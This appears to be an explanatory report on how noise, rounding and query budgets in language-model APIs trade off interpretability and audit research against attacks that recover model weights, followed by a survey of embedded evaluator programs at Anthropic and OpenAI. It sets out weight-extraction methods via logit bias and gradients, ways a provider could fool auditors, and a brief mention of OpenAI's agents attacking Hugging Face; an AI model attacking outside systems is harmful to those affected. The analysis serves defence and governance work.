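Noise distorts calibration measurements more, because they use the probabilities themselves. With the same noise, a yes-or-no answer that the model gives 80% would typically appear as anything from 66% to 89%. This spread tends to make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, however many questions the researcher asks. A researcher who knows the size of the noise can correct for the spread, so an operator could reduce the harm by publishing the size, which would tell an adaptive attacker little. Rounding probabilities to two decimals changes each by at most 0.005, which hardly affects calibration.

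Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logprob of the tokens in a text, so it depends heavily on the tokens the model did not expect. Suppose an API returns logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and 5% of a text's tokens fall outside them. If those tokens have an average logprob of −9 and the rest average −1.5, the true perplexity is 6.5, but leaving out the missing tokens gives 4.5. Perplexity also became slower to measure when OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for prompt tokens. A 1,000-token text now takes 1,000 queries, one for each token given the text before it.

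Noise in the reported logprobs has little effect on measurements of average logprob and perplexity. Over 10,000 tokens, noise of 0.5 changes the average logprob by about 0.005 and the perplexity by 0.5%. The same noise in the logits has a larger effect, because upward errors add more to the sum in the softmax than downward errors subtract. It lowers the average logprob by up to 0.125 and raises perplexity by up to 13%, and using a longer text does not reduce this error.

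### What researchers do with a logit bias

Researchers can use a logit bias to imitate fine-tuning. One method, which Carlini and colleagues cite, calculates how training changed a small model's logits and adds the same changes to a large model's logits. A list of banned tokens can't replace the logit bias here, because the method needs to add different amounts to different tokens.

Safety evaluators can also use logit bias to measure the probability of rare responses. Suppose a model almost always refuses a dangerous request but begins its answer with "Sure" once in 100,000 attempts. Estimating that probability to within 10% of its value by sampling takes about 10 million responses. It takes one query if the logit bias affects the returned logprobs.

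OpenAI changed its interface so that the bias no longer affects the logprobs, which makes this measurement only slightly harder. The evaluator can search for the smallest bias that makes the model choose "Sure". If the possible biases cover a range of 100, ten queries narrow the answer to within 0.1, which is an error of about 10% in the probability. That is nine more queries than the evaluator needed before the change. An attacker has to make a similar search for each of thousands of tokens, on thousands of prompts, which adds many millions of queries.

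### Noticing that a model has changed

Many providers offer a fixed version of a model, which researchers rely on to reproduce their results. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that regulators also rely on this, because they check a model once and assume that the provider will keep serving it. Real interfaces return slightly different logprobs when a query is repeated, but the paper's method uses simple statistics to account for this variation and can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. The paper also introduces TinyChange, a benchmark of small changes for comparing detection methods.

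That noise was accidental, and a defense could add much more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a researcher needs 1,800 queries before a change and 1,800 after it to detect a shift of 0.001 in one token's logprob at three standard errors. If the standard deviation is 0.1, each number rises to 180,000. Rounding to two decimals does less harm, because a shift of 0.001 still changes about one in ten reported values. If the service is otherwise perfectly repeatable, one changed value is enough to reveal an update.

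Repeatable noise might not interfere at all with comparing a model's responses before and after an update. If the operator computes the noise from the prompt's text and a secret key, the same prompt gets the same noise both times, and subtracting one response from the other cancels it. Attackers could do the same subtraction. If the update left the last layer unchanged, the differences would be noise-free combinations of that layer's columns, and someone who had saved enough responses could recover the layer from them. The operator would therefore have to change the key with every update. This would change all the outputs at once, so researchers could tell that something had changed but not how much.

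In their 2024 paper on leaking logits, Finlayson and colleagues argued that letting users detect changes to a model builds trust and makes providers more accountable. They also proposed using the structure of the logits to audit models without exposing the weights, and concluded that providers did not need to change their interfaces. Carlini and colleagues expected public demand to make it hard to hide logit information completely, but the providers of several leading models have since stopped returning logprobs.

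The accountability argument is more convincing for offering logprobs alone than for offering them with a logit bias, because detecting changes to a model takes only ordinary logprobs, while the cheap attacks on the last layer need both. Logprobs are slightly better training data for someone copying the model's behavior, but copies of some classifiers did almost as well when trained on the top class alone.

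Detecting a change in logprobs doesn't show whether it matters, because providers alter their software and hardware to improve performance, which can shift logprobs without making the model noticeably different. A dishonest provider could also recognize an auditor's fixed prompts and answer them with the old model.

### Methods that read activations

Suppose a research interface returns activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. A researcher wants to find the direction that separates true statements from false ones, and the average activations for the two groups differ by a vector of length 1. The noise in a single activation vector has a length of about 6.4, so it seems large enough to hide this difference.

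The researcher averages the activations of 5,000 true statements and subtracts the average for 5,000 false ones. The two groups are 1 apart and the noise left in the difference has a length of 0.13, so the direction is off by about 7 degrees. The resulting probe also works on the noisy activations of new statements, because it measures each vector along one direction, where the noise is only 0.1. Natural variation between statements would probably cause more mistakes than the defense. Repeatable noise would not change this result, since the noise on different statements is unrelated.

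A sparse autoencoder is more sensitive to noise because it measures many directions at once. Suppose its dictionary has 65,536 directions, about 100 of which are active at a typical token, and it counts a direction as active when the activation along it exceeds 0.3. Noise of 0.1 would push about 88 directions over that threshold by chance, so nearly half of the detections would be false. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would eliminate almost all false detections, but the autoencoder would also miss every genuine activation weaker than that.

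The limit on the number of vectors is an even bigger problem, because training an autoencoder on a large model commonly takes hundreds of millions of activation vectors or more. A query budget based on the earlier count of bits would allow at most about 2.1 million vectors for a 70-billion-parameter model.

An operator can reduce the risk by returning activations from only one point in the model, since solving for a linear layer's weights requires both its inputs and its outputs. The operator could also run the researcher's training code on its own servers and return only the trained autoencoder.

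### Methods that change activations

Researchers often use activation patching to measure a small difference on one prompt. Suppose a researcher replaces one activation while the model completes "The capital of France is", and this raises the logit of "Paris" relative to "London" by 0.02. If every returned logit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured change has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the effect. The researcher would have to run each version 900 times for the effect to equal three standard errors.

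Researchers usually want to test many components. Attention heads, for example, move information between tokens, and a model with 32 layers might have 32 heads in each layer. Patching all 1,024 heads would take about 460,000 runs, even if the researcher already knew the unpatched result exactly.

Rounding alone can hide the effect. If the interface rounds logits to one decimal place, raising a logit by 0.02 leaves the reported value unchanged four times out of five. Otherwise the reported value rises by 0.1, five times the real effect.

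Repeatable noise computed from the activations prevents researchers from measuring a component's effect on a single prompt by patching. The patched and unpatched runs get different noise, and each run gets the same noise every time, so averaging repeated runs doesn't remove it. Researchers could average the results of patching 900 different prompts, but that would show only the component's average effect across those prompts.

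Gradient attribution can approximate the results of thousands of patching runs in one calculation, but it is the hardest method to offer safely. The gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final activation vector is exactly that token's row of the last layer's weights, whereas other attacks recover the weights only up to an unknown transformation. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32,000 gradients reveal the entire layer. Noise gives little protection because the row is the same for every prompt, so averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the noise by a factor of ten, even if repeating a prompt always produced the same noise.

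Gradients also expose deeper weights in small networks. According to Carlini and colleagues, Milli and coauthors showed in 2019 that an attacker with gradients can copy a two-layer ReLU network almost exactly. An operator could return one attribution score per prompt token instead of the complete gradients, which would reveal much less and still be enough for many studies.

### Low precision inside the model

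Running a model at low precision can hide small effects even when the interface doesn't round its outputs, though no one intends this as a defense. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, which is a coarser step than rounding to one decimal place. If a model calculates its logits in this format, a patch that should raise a logit of 20 by 0.02 will usually leave it unchanged.

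When the whole model runs in 16 bits, a researcher who sees no change in a logit has still measured the model correctly, since this is how it behaves for customers. If the interface rounds a more precise logit, the model's behavior did change and the researcher missed it. An operator who rounds outputs can give a trusted researcher the missing digits by changing a setting. If the model itself runs in 16 bits, the operator has no further digits to give, and running it again at higher precision would produce them for a slightly different model.

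Researchers can likewise measure a model with quantized weights as precisely as the original, but their findings may not apply to the full-precision version.

### Whether researchers and attackers can remove the same noise

For a linear layer with known inputs, attackers can average away roughly any noise that researchers can, so noise does little to stop attackers unless it also stops researchers. For both, the number of extra queries needed grows with the square of the noise level. The attack on a layer with 8,192 inputs needed about 18,200 queries at a noise level of 0.01, and the probe above needed 10,000. A query budget large enough for the probe would only have to be doubled to allow the attack.

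For the last layer of a language model, noise hinders an attacker more than a researcher. When the noise doubles, a researcher who measures averages needs four times as many queries, but an attacker who wants the hidden dimension needs 16 times as many prompts. For example, measuring an average logprob to within 0.02 takes about 2,500 queries when the noise is 1 and 10,000 when it is 2. Extrapolation from the Mistral-7B experiments suggests that the attacker would need 160,000 and 2.6 million prompts at those noise levels, and each prompt may need thousands of queries. An operator could set a query budget large enough for the researcher but too small for the attacker.

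Attackers have more freedom than researchers to choose inputs, because any prompt that produces new activations gives them information about the same weights. They can use random pairs of tokens and never need to repeat one. A researcher studying how a model answers a particular question can't substitute another. If the noise is the same each time a prompt is repeated, the researcher can't average it out, but an attacker with enough different prompts still can.

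Attackers can also enlarge the effect they measure. The curvature attack overcame rounding and noise by using a probe step 30 times as large. A researcher could similarly push an activation 30 times as far, but this might put the model in a state that no real text would produce, and the researcher would then learn little about its normal behavior.

Noise combined with a query budget is tolerable for research on averages, such as perplexity or the typical effect of a change in wording. But it can hinder studies of small effects on individual prompts more than it hinders attempts to recover the weights.

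### What researchers have asked for

Researchers were asking for more access before anyone had recovered part of a commercial language model. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager studied structured access, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their work as part of the evidence that existing APIs were too shallow and inflexible for much research and evaluation. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) suggested that outside reviewers may need activations, older versions of a model and the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It noted that a company can offer the base model through an API without handing over its weights.

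Black-box access lets auditors see only a model's outputs, while white-box access lets them see its weights, activations and gradients. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it to see what it might do. They also wanted auditors to see information about how the company developed and deployed the model.

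*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box audits work on any kind of model, reflect how the system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than audits with deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, since black-box access can be the minimum without being sufficient. But the case for black-box audits depends on auditors seeing the same outputs as customers. If an operator degrades outputs only for accounts it finds suspicious, and flags an auditor's account by mistake, the auditor will test a worse model than the one the public uses.

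*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed as an open question how intermediate forms of access affect the risk of model theft. The experiments on single layers and small networks resolve only part of it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides evaluators' access into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. It links all three to the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires companies that sign it to give evaluators adequate resources. Noise makes time more important because it increases the number of queries needed. At 60 queries a minute, the 225,000 queries for a noisy MMLU score would take about two and a half days.

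Academic programs often help researchers pay for queries. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programs, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Several of the others, judging by their names, award credits or subscriptions. Credits can pay for the repeated queries needed to average out noise, but they don't provide access to activations or gradients that the interface doesn't expose.

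### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can give exact outputs to a few people it trusts instead of degrading outputs for everyone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for this after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The problem arose long before release, so neither a test of the finished model nor better outputs from a public API could have caught it.

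Anthropic announced the first of the two main arrangements in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. According to Сизов's report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

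Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, but it can't veto publication. METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified. An interpretability result could easily fall under the architecture category. A model's hidden dimension, for example, is architectural information, and OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold it.

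METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it, which is broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

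OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company provides model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

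Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may say so.

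Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, but can't publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

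Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

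Embedded researchers don't need to average away noise that the company adds only for outsiders, and they can study training and monitoring as well as outputs. But other scientists can't repeat their measurements and may not see the evidence for them. Anyone can check a result obtained through a noisy public interface, though some results can't be obtained that way. Trusted access also reaches few people, with six from METR at Anthropic and six from Apollo Research at OpenAI.

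Interpretability is only a small part of these arrangements so far. Of OpenAI's four assessors, only Goodfire is described as focusing on model internals. It will publish some of what it learns, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
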